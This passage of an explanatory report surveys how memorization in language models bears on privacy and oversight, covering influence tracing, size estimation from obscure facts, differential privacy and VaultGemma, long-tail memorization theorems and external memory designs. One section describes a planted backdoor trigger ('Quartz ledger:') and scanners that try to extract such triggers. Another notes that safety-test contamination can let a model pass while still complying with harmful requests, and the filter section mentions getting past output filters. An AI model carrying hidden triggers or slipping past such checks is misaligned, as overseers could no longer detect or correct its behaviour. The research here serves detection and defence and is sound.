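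Influence functions can also find documents that share no wording with the output. Shokri and colleagues found that a few unusual training examples, especially mislabelled ones, influenced predictions for most inputs. Among the photographs, the explanations repeatedly returned pictures of a bear, a bird and a beaver eating fish, all labelled as fish. These examples would be useful to an auditor looking for faulty training data, but because they come up so often, they may not help much in explaining any particular prediction.

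Like counterfactual memorization, exact influence functions require retraining the model once for each example, with that example left out. Shokri and colleagues could do that for a simple classifier and 2,000 records, but for a large language model researchers have to approximate the result.

Tracing is most informative when an output depends heavily on a few documents, as it does when the model has memorized them. If an answer comes from a general rule learned from thousands of documents, removing any one of them would barely change the answer. If models memorized less, overseers could therefore probably trace fewer outputs to a clear source.

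### Estimating the size of a closed model

AI companies often don't disclose how many parameters their best models have, but outsiders can estimate the number from the rare facts a model can reproduce. A model can't deduce when an obscure museum opened, so it has to store the year. If the museum could plausibly have opened in any of 500 years, storing the right one takes about 9 bits.

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) assembled 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity and removed 89 that were ambiguous or faulty. Li calibrated the test on 93 models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score. Newer models scored no higher than older ones of the same size, within the margin of error, so better training methods don't seem to distort the test's estimates of model size.

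Li used this relationship to estimate the sizes of closed models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 82.6% of the questions correctly, which corresponds to about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% prediction interval of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. This range is probably too narrow, because estimates above about a trillion parameters depend on only two models of known size.

A model can also refuse to give a fact it has stored. The estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 is about 236 billion parameters, roughly a quarter of the estimate for the earlier Opus 4.5. Li attributes the drop to more frequent refusals, so the estimate for a model that often refuses is only a lower bound.

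Wrong answers can reveal how models are related. Two separately trained models seldom invent the same wrong answer to an obscure question, so frequent shared errors suggest that they share weights or a common ancestor. By this test, each step in the series from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 involved substantial retraining. A regulator could use it to check a company's claim that a new product is only a minor update.

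The original questions include 345 about named computer scientists and their work. That information is public, but questions about patients would test for a privacy breach in the same way. The method works only because large models store so many obscure facts.

### Recovering planted triggers

Overseers struggle to find a backdoor because they don't know the trigger that activates it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a harmless example in which a small model learns to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even if the user suggests a wrong answer. In some training examples, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question and the target answer agrees with the user. After training, the model accepts a user's suggestion of Quito if the phrase is present and otherwise answers Lima. It still gets about 88% of ordinary questions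 right, as it would without the backdoor, so a test on such questions would not detect the backdoor.

If the model has memorized the trigger phrase, an overseer may be able to extract it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues that relies on this. It has the suspect model generate text without a prompt, in the hope that the trigger will appear among the memorized training data. The overseer is then using extraction for safety, while a privacy defender tries to prevent it.

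The same paper tested this idea on a backdoor that responds to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples from the model was related to the trigger. It was a question about the title of the fourth book and would not have activated the backdoor. The researchers' scoring method ranked this sample second, but it ranked meaningless numbers first and third.

A trigger that can take many wordings gives the model no single phrase to memorize, which may be why the samples revealed so little. Training could also matter. Developers often fine-tune a model only on its answers, so it gets no practice at producing the prompts and might respond to a trigger that it could not recite.

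### Test answers in the training data

Memorization can also mislead an overseer. Developers and regulators judge models partly by their scores on standard tests, and many of the questions are on the internet. If the answers were in the training data, a model may recall them and score higher than its ability warrants. Researchers call this contamination. A model that can solve 60% of new problems and has memorized the answers to a fifth of the test will score 68%.

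Contamination can make a model look safer as well as more capable. If a model was trained on a safety test's harmful requests and the correct refusals, it may pass the test but still comply with similar requests that weren't in its training data.

Li tried to limit contamination by excluding questions about machine-learning researchers, whose work is especially common in training data. But Li has published the questions, so later models may learn the answers from them. By Li's formula, about 210 extra correct answers, or 16% of the final set, would make a model look ten times as large. At 9 bits each, those answers would take up less than 2,000 bits, which a model could store in roughly 500 parameters at 3.6 bits per parameter.

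An overseer can look for contamination with extraction and membership inference, but a failed attack doesn't prove that a question was absent from the training data. Writing new questions after training has ended and keeping them secret is more reliable. The overseer, like the privacy defender, would benefit here from a model that memorized less.

### Who should have access

Anyone who can query a model can use Li's method, but tracing an output requires access to the training data, and recording features requires access to the activations. Whoever has that access can also learn about the people in the data, so giving it to more overseers increases the risk to privacy.

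Oksuz and colleagues distinguish five ways in which an attacker can get an explanation:

- The service returns it with a prediction.
- The attacker works out an approximate explanation from the predictions alone.
- Someone shares, leaks or steals a report that the service produced for another person.
- The attacker has inside access to the model or its training.
- The company publishes a readable model that imitates the original.

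A safeguard against one of these may do nothing about the others. A company that stops giving explanations can still be vulnerable to an attacker who derives them, and query limits are useless once a readable model is public.

Access should therefore depend on what each person needs to check. A loan applicant needs the reasons for one decision, which a bank can usually give without showing other customers' records. An outside regulator may need to know that a harmful answer came from a mislabelled document, but not whose document it was. Anyone who scans a model for triggers should protect the sampled outputs as carefully as the training data, because those outputs may contain other memorized text.

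Attackers can read anything a company publishes to let the public check its model, and the company cannot reliably withdraw it. Differentially private explanations would limit what attackers could learn about any one person, but would lose some quality.

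## Private training and what it does to interpretability

Researchers can test whether memorization makes models hard to interpret by removing memorized data from a finished model, or by studying models whose developers limited memorization from the start, with a mathematical guarantee. If the third step of the four-step claim is right, models trained this way should be easier to interpret than ordinary ones. Researchers have mostly found that explanations of image models get worse with such training, although their measurements can't cleanly separate a more opaque model from a different or less accurate one. Nobody seems to have run this test on language models yet.

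### The guarantee

A training algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible trained models,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The probabilities come from the randomness in training. If δ is zero, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. That factor is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1, 7.4 when ε is 2 and 1,097 when ε is 7, so a smaller ε means stronger protection. Researchers call ε the privacy budget. δ allows for rare failures. An algorithm that published each record in full with probability δ would still satisfy the definition, so developers usually keep δ below one divided by the number of records.

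Differential privacy directly limits counterfactual memorization. For example, models label the blurred photograph correctly 15% of the time without training on it and 95% of the time after training on it. With ε = 2 and a negligible δ, training on it could cut the error rate from 85% to 11.5% at best, so models would label it correctly at most 88.5% of the time. With ε = 0.1, the limit would be 16.6%.

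The guarantee also limits membership inference. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (Manna and Sett, 2024) points out that an ε of 0.1 caps an attacker's success rate at 52.5%, compared with 50% for guessing, while an ε above 7 in theory allows more than 99%. These caps assume an attacker who already knows almost all of the training data, and real attacks succeed much less often.

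Anything computed from a privately trained model alone is as private as the model, including explanations of its predictions. Private training therefore protects against attacks that use gradients or other explanations derived from the model, but it doesn't protect training examples that are shown as explanations.

### Clipping gradients and adding noise

The usual way to obtain the guarantee is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016. Saifullah, Mercier and colleagues (2024), in *The privacy-explainability trade-off*, describe its main steps:

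1. Draw a random batch, giving every training example the same small chance of inclusion.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for each example separately. The gradient g is a list with one number per parameter, showing how the loss would change if that parameter changed.
3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C by replacing g with g / max(1, ‖g‖/C), where ‖g‖ is its length.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise with standard deviation σC to every number in the total, and divide by the batch size.
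5. Update the parameters, and add the privacy cost of the step to a running total. Training has to stop before the total exceeds the budget.

Suppose a model has two parameters, C is 1 and the batch contains three examples.

| Example | Gradient | Length | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| B | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | (0.3, 0.4) |
| C | (0.6, −0.8) | 1 | (0.6, −0.8) |

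Without clipping, the gradients add up to (3.9, 3.6), mostly from example A. Clipping reduces the total to (1.5, 0.4). If σ is 0.6, the noise might be (−0.4, 0.5), which makes the total (1.1, 0.9) and the average about (0.37, 0.30). Nobody who sees that average can tell with much confidence whether A was in the batch.

In a batch this small, the noise nearly drowns out the useful signal as well. Google's VaultGemma, a language model trained this way, used batches of about 518,000 examples and a σ of 0.61. One example can add at most C to the total in any direction, which is about the size of the noise. If 1% of the examples push the parameters the same way with gradients of length C, together they add more than 5,000 times as much as one example can. General patterns can therefore survive noise that hides most details found in only one example.

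Random batches also help, because a record has no influence on a training step if it isn't in that step's batch. By Google's figures, each piece of text had roughly a 1 in 25,000 chance of entering any given batch, which keeps the privacy loss from each of the 100,000 steps very low.

### VaultGemma

VaultGemma has 1 billion parameters, and at its release in 2025 it was the largest openly downloadable language model trained privately from the beginning. Google trained it on the same 13-trillion-token dataset it had used for its Gemma 2 models. The differential privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

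The developers tested for memorization on about a million training passages, using the same kind of 50-token test as for Gemini 2.5. They found no exact matches and no near matches, which they defined as differing by at most 10%. Every non-private Gemma model they tested reproduced some training text.

The protection cost a good deal of ability. The *VaultGemma* report gives these scores, in percent:

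| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about social situations (SIQA) | 46.2 | 49.3 | Not given |
| School science questions (ARC-Easy) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia answered from memory (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

The developers conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier. Their model scored 28% as high as Gemma 3 on trivia, the largest gap among the four tests. The other three tests are multiple-choice, so guessing raises the scores, but the trivia gap is still the largest after correcting for guessing. Merullo and colleagues' edit, which deleted rarely used weights, also damaged factual recall more than reasoning. However, Gemma 3 is a newer model with different training, so private training may not account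 for the whole gap.

### What the guarantee leaves out

VaultGemma's guarantee protects individual sequences, but a person's secret may appear in many of them. If it appears in k sequences, the guarantee for all of them together weakens from a factor of e^ε to e^(kε). Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times, and the report states that repeated sequences count as separate units. With ε = 2, the factor is e¹⁴ (about 1.2 million) for seven copies and e¹⁰⁰ for a home address on fifty web pages, both too large to provide real protection.

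This is because the training algorithm clips the gradient from each of the fifty pages separately, and all fifty gradients push the model towards the same address. A developer could instead protect everything about one person as a single unit, but would have to know which documents concern the same person, which is very hard to work out across trillions of tokens of web text.

Developers often apply differential privacy only when they fine-tune, which leaves the data from the model's initial training unprotected. Google's team warns that calling such a model private can create a false sense of security. The privacy budget, ε, is also an imperfect guide to how much a model leaks in practice. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) found that models trained with the same ε can differ in measured privacy.

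Private training also does not protect what users type. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) describes a test on a small GPT-2 model fine-tuned privately with ε between 2 and 8. An attacker who saw activations from the middle of the network matched them to the right prompt every time, from a set of 1,500 new prompts.

### More false statements

When a private model hasn't learned a fact, it often outputs a made-up one instead of "I don't know." In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) asked models to write Wikipedia articles from their titles. A program split each generated article into single claims, and another language model checked them against the real article. The table gives the average percentage of claims that passed.

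| Subject of the articles | Gemma 3 1B | VaultGemma | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 51.9 | 43.2 | 27.7 |
| Science | 50.4 | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Random sample | 26.6 | 22.0 | 17.6 |

The most striking result is that VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2 XL on science. Wikipedia's editors created the science articles after 2020, so VaultGemma had probably trained on them, while GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, could not have. Gemma 2 2B, which trained on the same data as VaultGemma but without privacy protections, scored 50.3% on science, though it is also twice as large. The automatic checker often disagreed with human judges about whether the source supported a claim, so the exact percentages matter less than the ranking.

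Private fine-tuning had a similar but smaller effect. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, got 32.9% of its claims about AI right before fine-tuning and 37.7% after ordinary fine-tuning on relevant articles. After private fine-tuning with an ε of 8, it got 31.6% right, so it seems to have learned nothing useful from the articles. Facts from its initial, non-private training were largely unaffected.

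Ramesh and colleagues suggest that private models make more factual errors because they spread their probability over more possible next tokens, and some of that probability goes to wrong answers. Ordinary measures of quality, such as perplexity, can miss these errors. Privately fine-tuned models often had better (lower) perplexity on an article's topic than non-private ones but made more factual errors about it.

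They also tested how often a fact must appear before a privately trained model learns it. They trained small GPT-2 models on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, in 15 passes through the data. Without private training, a pretrained model learned facts that appeared once per pass. With an ε of 13 or less, it learned none, even those it saw 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all. So a secret that the formal guarantee doesn't cover may still be safe in practice. But the experiment was tiny, with five facts at each frequency. VaultGemma's enormous batches also make repeated facts easier to learn, and it must have learned some because it answered some trivia questions.

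A model that stores fewer facts leaves an overseer fewer to explain, but it also makes more errors that someone has to catch.

### When privacy costs almost nothing

Researchers long expected private training to work badly in very large models. The algorithm adds noise to every parameter, so the total length of the noise grows with the square root of their number. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Privacy for Free in the Overparameterized Regime*, proved that this need not hurt. They studied a random features model, which is a two-layer network whose first layer keeps its random starting weights while only the second layer learns:

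f(x) = φ(Vx)ᵀθ

Here x is an input of d numbers, V is the fixed random matrix, φ is a simple nonlinear function, and θ holds the p trainable parameters. With n training examples, private training adds to the error on new data by at most roughly

d/(nε) + √(d/n) + √(n/d^1.5)

The formula omits constants and logarithmic factors. The number of parameters doesn't appear in it, so a model can be arbitrarily large. All three terms shrink towards zero if n is much larger than d but much smaller than d^1.5, and ε is much larger than d/n. The proof also requires p to be at least on the order of n², well-behaved inputs, bounded labels, and a φ from a family that includes common functions such as tanh. Each training step is very small and uses the whole dataset.

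The result relies on surplus data. A model of this kind needs only about d examples to learn what it can, and its error then stays level until the number of examples, n, approaches d^1.5. The extra examples make the average gradient more reliable, so it can tolerate the noise added for privacy.

The theorem describes what happens as datasets grow without limit, so it provides little information about a particular dataset. Bombari and Mondelli give CIFAR-10, with 50,000 images of about 3,000 numbers each, as an example of the data they have in mind. With ε = 1, the three terms add up to about 0.86 before including the logarithmic factors, while a model that always outputs zero has an error of around 1. Their experiments are more encouraging. They trained ordinary two-layer networks privately on handwritten digits, and accuracy rose with network size up to about 100,000 parameters, then stayed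 level up to 10 million.

Private training is clearer evidence than most that capacity and leakage are separate. Tan and colleagues proved that extra parameters make membership inference easier in ordinary linear regression, but a privately trained model can have enormous spare capacity and still be guaranteed to leak little. VaultGemma has many more training tokens than parameters, which puts it far outside the theorem's conditions, so its loss of ability doesn't contradict the theorem.

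Whether a private model learns useful features also depends on how clearly the data shows them. In *Understanding Private Learning From Feature Perspective*, Ding, Lei and colleagues (2025) analysed a small image network. Each picture has one patch that reveals its class, such as a wheel for a car, and one patch of random background. Private training needed a stronger signal from the informative patch than ordinary training. They also concluded that private training usually memorizes the background when ordinary training does.

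The second conclusion calls for caution because the analysis leaves out clipping. Under a true privacy guarantee with ε = 2, a model's average error rate on new examples can be at most about 7.4 times its error rate on the training set, plus δ. So the model cannot fit the training set almost perfectly by memorizing backgrounds and then fail on new examples.

### Heat maps from private image models

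Most research on explaining private models concerns image classifiers and heat maps, which score each part of an image by its importance to the prediction. Naidu, Priyanshu and colleagues (2021), in *When Differential Privacy Meets Interpretability*, ran an early test on pictures of cats and dogs. They weighted each picture by its heat map, so that mainly the highlighted parts remained, and measured how much confidence the model lost. If the map highlights the right parts, the loss should be small. The loss averaged 2% without private training, 6% with ε = 10 and 13% with ε = 0.5. The private models were also less accurate.

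Saifullah and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, with nine explanation methods, seven network architectures and eleven datasets of images or time series. In one test of fidelity, they covered patches of an image, starting with those the heat map marked as most important, and tracked the model's confidence. They then repeated the process starting with the least important patches. The further apart the two confidence curves are, the better the map reflects what the model uses. Privately trained models ranked last on this test in almost every comparison, and their heat maps were usually noisier.

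Private versions of one architecture, ConvNeXt, were an exception on another test, which checks whether a heat map stays stable when the image barely changes. They ranked highest for every kind of image except medical ones. Methods that cover parts of the input and measure how the output changes also degraded less than methods based on gradients. Some of the damage may therefore lie in the gradients, and a tool that doesn't use them would avoid that part.

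Manna and Sett instead tested whether a private model's explanations match those of an ordinary model with the same architecture. They trained three networks to detect pneumonia and tuberculosis in chest X-rays, with ε from 0.4 to 10, and compared heat maps only where both models made the same diagnosis. With two of the five explanation methods, the models' heat maps disagreed on whether a pixel counted for or against the diagnosis in over 45% of cases, close to the 50% expected by chance. For the other three methods, the researchers compared how the two models ranked the pixels that counted in favour, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average never exceeded 0.32, so at most about two thirds of pixel pairs were in the same order, compared with half expected by chance.

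The paper reports that the early layers of the private and ordinary models represented images almost identically and that the later layers diverged. For most layers, it found no statistical link between the two models in how sensitive the output was to that layer's activations. The paper concludes that the sensitivities are independent, but a test that fails to find a link doesn't prove there is none.

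To fix this, they keep the ordinary model and add noise to its heat maps instead. A physician found some of the resulting maps useful, but this approach gives the model itself no privacy guarantee.

### More opaque, or only different

Two models can reach the same diagnosis in different ways, and accurate explanations of them would then differ, so low agreement between heat maps is weak evidence of opacity. Interpreting the 0.32 requires knowing how well the heat maps of two ordinary networks agree when they start from different random weights, which Manna and Sett's main comparison doesn't include. Saifullah and colleagues provide a partial substitute because they also trained models by federated learning, in which several parties train separate copies and a server averages the results. Without added noise, those models' heat maps stayed closer to the originals than the private models' did,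 so private training seems to change explanations more than federated learning alone does.

Fidelity tests are better evidence because they compare an explanation with the model it describes, but their scores also depend on how accurate the model is. Private training cut one network's accuracy from 87% to 59% on images of everyday objects. A less accurate model is often less confident, and confidence that starts at 60% has less room to fall when someone covers the important patches than confidence that starts at 95%. The fidelity score can therefore drop even if the heat map is just as faithful.

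Manna and Sett seem to avoid this problem, because most of their private models were about as accurate as the ordinary ones. But their figures are hard to reconcile. Two models that are each right on at least 93% of images must agree on at least 86% of them, yet in roughly 30% of cases the reported agreement was 50% or lower.

The most informative evidence comes from artificial images whose designers know exactly which shapes determine the class. On these images, private training lowered accuracy by only four to seven points, yet the heat maps spread into areas irrelevant to the class. An overseer would want to know whether the heat maps were wrong or the models had come to rely on those areas, but this test can't distinguish the two.

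Other work studies how networks represent concepts internally, which is closer to what interpretability researchers do with language models. A concept activation vector is a direction in a network's activations that separates, for example, images with a certain skin texture from images without it, much like a linear probe. Lucieri, Dengel and Ahmed (2023), in *Translating theory into practice*, found that the vectors' accuracy fell on average and varied more under private training, according to Manna and Sett's account of the work. If a concept is harder to find in the activations, the model is harder to read in a fairly direct sense, unless it never learned the concept.

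By contrast, *Revisiting Privacy-Utility Trade-off for DP Training with Pre-existing Knowledge* (2024) shows heat maps that still pick out the important objects after a modified form of private training, though it offers only pictures as evidence. Overall, private training makes common explanation tools less reliable on image models. It is unclear how much of that is due to greater opacity, but none of these studies found the general improvement that the four-step claim predicts.

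### The missing study of circuits

No published study appears to trace circuits or train sparse autoencoders in a language model with a differential privacy guarantee. The closest is *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2025), which does both on models trained with federated learning. Federated learning keeps each party's data on its own machines but doesn't by itself limit what the final model memorizes.

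The results of such a study are hard to predict. A privately trained model has to rely on patterns that many examples share, which are the ones people can most easily name. But private training also leaves random noise in every weight, and a circuit may need extra connections to compensate for it.

VaultGemma's weights are public, so anyone could start on the question. A fair comparison is hard to find, because Gemma 3 is much more capable and GPT-2 has a different architecture and training data. The best control would be a copy of VaultGemma trained on the same text without clipping or noise, and stopped when its loss matched VaultGemma's. If VaultGemma had smaller circuits than this control for the same tasks, that would support the third step of the claim.

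### Models with scrambled internals

Some privacy schemes hide what a model is doing instead of limiting what it learns. A company that runs a language model on someone else's server may want to keep its prompts secret from the server's owner. Encrypting the whole computation is very slow, so some researchers propose scrambling it, for example by shuffling the activations or renumbering the tokens according to a secret key. This protects users' prompts but not the training data.

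Florencio and Barton (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation*, tested whether researchers can still find circuits in such a model. They trained a copy of GPT-2 Small with randomly renumbered tokens and gave it a version of the name task that Elimadi used. To see where the answer forms, they copied activations from one sentence into another and checked how the prediction changed. The same attention heads mattered as in the standard model, but the signal was more spread out. The standard model's prediction was largely fixed by layer 8 of 12, while the renumbered model's was still changing in the last three layers.

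Florencio and Barton attribute the difference to the scrambling, but that is doubtful. Token numbers are arbitrary labels, and a network that starts from random weights has no information about the original numbering, so renumbering alone should not affect what it learns. They compared their model with OpenAI's original GPT-2, which was trained on different text, and the difference in text could easily explain the more diffuse signal. The match between individual heads is also surprising, since the order of heads within a layer normally depends on the random starting weights.

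Scrambling is closer to secrecy than to opacity, because anyone with the key can undo it. It may not even keep the prompts secret, since Florencio and Barton cite an attack that recovers nearly all of them from shuffled activations. An outside auditor without the key could therefore find the model harder to read than a determined attacker finds the prompts.

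## Where the information goes when memorization is limited

Limiting memorization may only move the information elsewhere, where it could be just as exposed or just as hard to inspect. The system may instead lose the information altogether, as VaultGemma's poor trivia scores suggest. Two mathematical results indicate that, for some tasks, a system must keep details of single training examples somewhere or become less accurate.

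### The long-tail argument

Vitaly Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, starts from the fact that many datasets have a long tail. A collection of bird photographs has thousands of pictures of common species and a single picture of many rare ones. The argument rests on these premises:

1. The data contain many types of example, a few common and most of them rare.
2. The learner doesn't know in advance how common each type is.
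3. For some types, it cannot work out the right label until it has seen an example.
4. From a single example, it cannot tell whether the type is moderately rare and likely to turn up again, or so rare that it never will.

A learner that ignores every one-off example will get the moderately rare types wrong, and together these make up a good part of the data. The only way to avoid this is to memorize the labels of all the one-offs, including the useless ones. Feldman proves that

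error ≥ best possible error + τ × (expected number of one-offs that the learner gets wrong)

Here τ is the average frequency of a type that appeared exactly once in the training set. In Feldman's numerical example, there are 50,000 training examples and 50,000 types, and the i-th most common type has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the training examples are the only ones of their type, and τ is about 0.47/50,000. With ten equally common labels, a learner that guesses the labels of these examples gets nine in ten wrong, which adds about 7 percentage points to a best possible error of about 15%.

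Differential privacy, regularization and compression all limit memorization, and Feldman uses the theory to explain why they can reduce accuracy most for the less common groups in a population. The people whom a privacy measure protects most may therefore get the least accurate results from the model.

### Storing details that don't matter

*When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) proves that a learner sometimes has to store nearly everything in an example, including details irrelevant to the task, even though the example's label takes up only a few bits.

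Suppose an internet provider trains a model on support records to recognize faults, and only one record describes a particular fault. That record lists the router type, the software version, the customer's phone number and a hundred other details. A few of these help identify the fault and the rest are incidental, but one record is not enough to tell which. To recognize the next case, the model has to keep almost all of them. With twenty records of the same fault, the model could keep the details they share and drop the phone numbers.

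For tasks of this kind, with n training examples of d bits each, any learner close to the best possible accuracy must satisfy

I(X; M | P) ≥ c·n·d

X is the training set, M is the trained model, P is the true distribution of the data, and c is a constant. The left side is the information the model holds about its training examples beyond what follows from the true distribution. It resembles the unintended memorization that Morris and colleagues would measure with a perfect reference model.

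In a simplified version of one task, the model sees the beginning of an unfamiliar bit string once and must later continue the string from a random point. A model whose error is within one percentage point of the best possible must keep at least 86% of what it saw, according to the researchers' formula.

The theorem doesn't show that an attacker could extract the stored details. But in experiments on artificial data, Brown and colleagues recovered over 97% of the bits in one-off examples just by querying simple classifiers.

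### Where the premises fail

A learner given the true distribution in advance would not need to store anything about the training set. Plentiful data also weakens the result. When all types are equally common and there are as many examples as types, about 37% of the examples are the only example of their type. With ten times as many examples, the share falls to about 0.005%. It falls much more slowly in long-tailed data, because new rare types keep appearing.

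A developer may also know from outside the training data that some details are irrelevant. Phone numbers never identify a router fault, so the provider can delete that field before training without losing accuracy. The theorem applies only when nobody can give the algorithm this kind of information.

Finally, both results concern near-optimal accuracy. A large language model has room for only a tiny part of its training data, so it must already do without most of the data's tail, yet people still find such models useful. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, it is unclear how far the theorems carry over to typical datasets. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) extends the theory, but again for cases with a single relevant example.

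The loss could also be larger than the theorems imply. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that a model can combine rare examples it has memorized to handle new combinations of them.

Where the theorems' premises hold, the system will get a rare case wrong unless the information about it is in the weights, in a store outside them or in the prompt. The theorems don't require it to be in the weights. Brown and colleagues count everything the learner produces as the model. For a method that compares each new input with stored examples, that includes the examples.

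### Databases of readable facts

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, built language models that look up facts in a database. A program marked 54.6 million facts in Wikipedia articles, each consisting of an entity, a relation and a value, such as Napoleon, birthplace and Ajaccio. The training loss left out the values, so training did not reward memorizing them, and the model learned to write a query instead. When the finished model writes a query, a program finds the closest match in the database and inserts the value into the text.

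A language model with 382 million parameters that looks up facts in a database got 31.9% of its claims right when it wrote short biographies. An ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same text, got 14.0%, and a Llama model with 7 billion parameters got 34.0%. People can read every database entry and every query the model makes. They can also make the model forget a fact by deleting its entry, which worked on a standard test without harming the model's other abilities.

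A later design is more accurate but harder to follow. *Co-LMLM* (Yair Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaced the written query with a vector taken from the model's activations at the point where it needs a fact. Biographies by the 360-million-parameter model were 34.2% accurate, compared with 22.9% for the researchers' own rebuild of the older design. An overseer can still read the fact that the model fetched and trace it to a source document, but nobody can read the query, so the difficulty has moved from seeing how the model stores a fact to seeing why it picked that one. On one set of questions about obscure subjects, most of the model's errors came from fetching the wrong entry.

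Some facts also stay in the weights. With the database switched off, the 360-million-parameter model correctly completed 27.4% of a set of factual sentences, compared with 46.3% for an ordinary model. Some of its correct answers, such as common occupations, may have been guesses. On trivia questions it scored 6.0% against 7.5%, but the ordinary model's score was so low that this comparison shows almost nothing. A phone number that the marking program missed would enter the weights in the usual way.

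The main privacy advantage of a database is access control. A company can let its couriers look up a customer's number and refuse everyone else, which it cannot do reliably with a number in a model's weights. The main disadvantage is the risk of theft. Ten thousand phone numbers fit into a very small file, and a thief who copies it can read them all without any further attack.

Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026), in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, note that an organization can shut down a query service but cannot withdraw records or weights it has already shared. A query service can still leak, however. *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reviews attacks that extract private documents through a chatbot's answers, including attacks on commercial systems, and proposes differential privacy as a defence. Another defence is to return only documents that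 closely match the question, but in *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025), an attack still extracted a substantial amount of data when this limit was strict enough to block about half of the relevant documents.

Facts from a database reach the model through its prompt, and an application can also put facts there directly, for example by adding the customer's number to the courier's request. The weights then don't need to contain these facts. But anyone who can read the conversation or its logs can see them, and, as the cancer survivor's insurance form showed, a model can use what is in its prompt in ways the user never sees.

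### Learned memory tables

Other designs add a separate memory that the model fills during training. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) describes Engram, a memory table from DeepSeek. A fixed formula turns each run of two or three tokens into row numbers, and the model adds the contents of those rows to its activations. A gate controls how much the model adds, which is greatest at the end of familiar phrases such as "Alexander the Great".

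The table held 5.7 billion of one model's 26.7 billion parameters. When the researchers switched it off, the model kept only 29% to 44% of its scores on factual tests but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension. The model had never trained without the table, so some of the loss may be due to the disruption. Even so, the results separate stored facts from reading comprehension fairly cleanly.

Each row is a learned vector, and the model combines several of them at every token (*N-Gram Memories at Two Bits*, 2026), so the rows can't be read as records. Different phrases can share a row, so erasing the rows for one phone number could damage the model's predictions on unrelated text. A ten-digit number usually takes more than three tokens, so its parts would be in different rows, and the rest of the network would have to connect them to a name.

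In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2025) divided the memory by topic. They sorted 3.2 billion web documents into a tree and gave each branch its own block of weights, which the model loads only for related text. The memory helped most with rare facts. For the chemical elements that appear least often in the data, a 1.4-billion-parameter model gave the right atomic number 17% of the time without the memory and 83% with it.

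A company could withhold a block of memory from some users. Cutting off access to the one-sixteenth of a smaller model's memory that best matched the questions lowered its score on atomic numbers from 70% to 20%. But the smallest blocks in that model cover about 780,000 documents each on average, so deleting one to remove a phone number would also delete a lot of other information. The shared weights also train on every document and may keep a copy of the number.

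In *MemoryLLM*, Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026) tried to make the memory itself easier to interpret. Their MLP layers receive only the current token, without its context, so anyone can compute the output for every token in the vocabulary and store the results in a table. Related tokens, such as personal names or places, draw on similar parts of the layer. But a layer that receives one token at a time cannot recognize a full name, so the attention layers would have to link a customer to a number. The design also performed worse than an ordinary transformer. Restoring context to some of the MLP parameters closed most of the gap, but it also brought back much of the difficulty of interpreting them.

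Learned memory can be partly meaningful. *MoME* (2026) found that a word with several senses tends to activate the same memory slot each time it is used in the same sense. But *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found meaningful patterns in ordinary MLP layers too, so a few readable slots don't show that a memory layer is more readable than the layers it supplements.

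### Filters and incomplete deletion

An output filter blocks answers that contain protected text, such as a ten-digit number, but the text stays in the weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model without the filter. A user may also get past a simple filter by asking for the digits as words. If the filter works from a list, the company has to keep a file of the numbers it wants to protect. Storing them in scrambled form may not help much, because a computer can try all ten billion ten-digit numbers. Filters can also mislead an overseer, because tests of the filtered system no longer show what the model has stored.

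Editing a finished model can also leave information behind, as the curvature edit did. A common check is to train the edited model a little more and see whether the deleted material returns.

In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026), knowledge deleted with either of two methods came back after further training on text that didn't contain the answers. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that training on text about different subjects can restore deleted knowledge if the format is the same. A company that deletes one customer's number from a model and later trains it on other customers' records in the same layout might therefore bring the number back.

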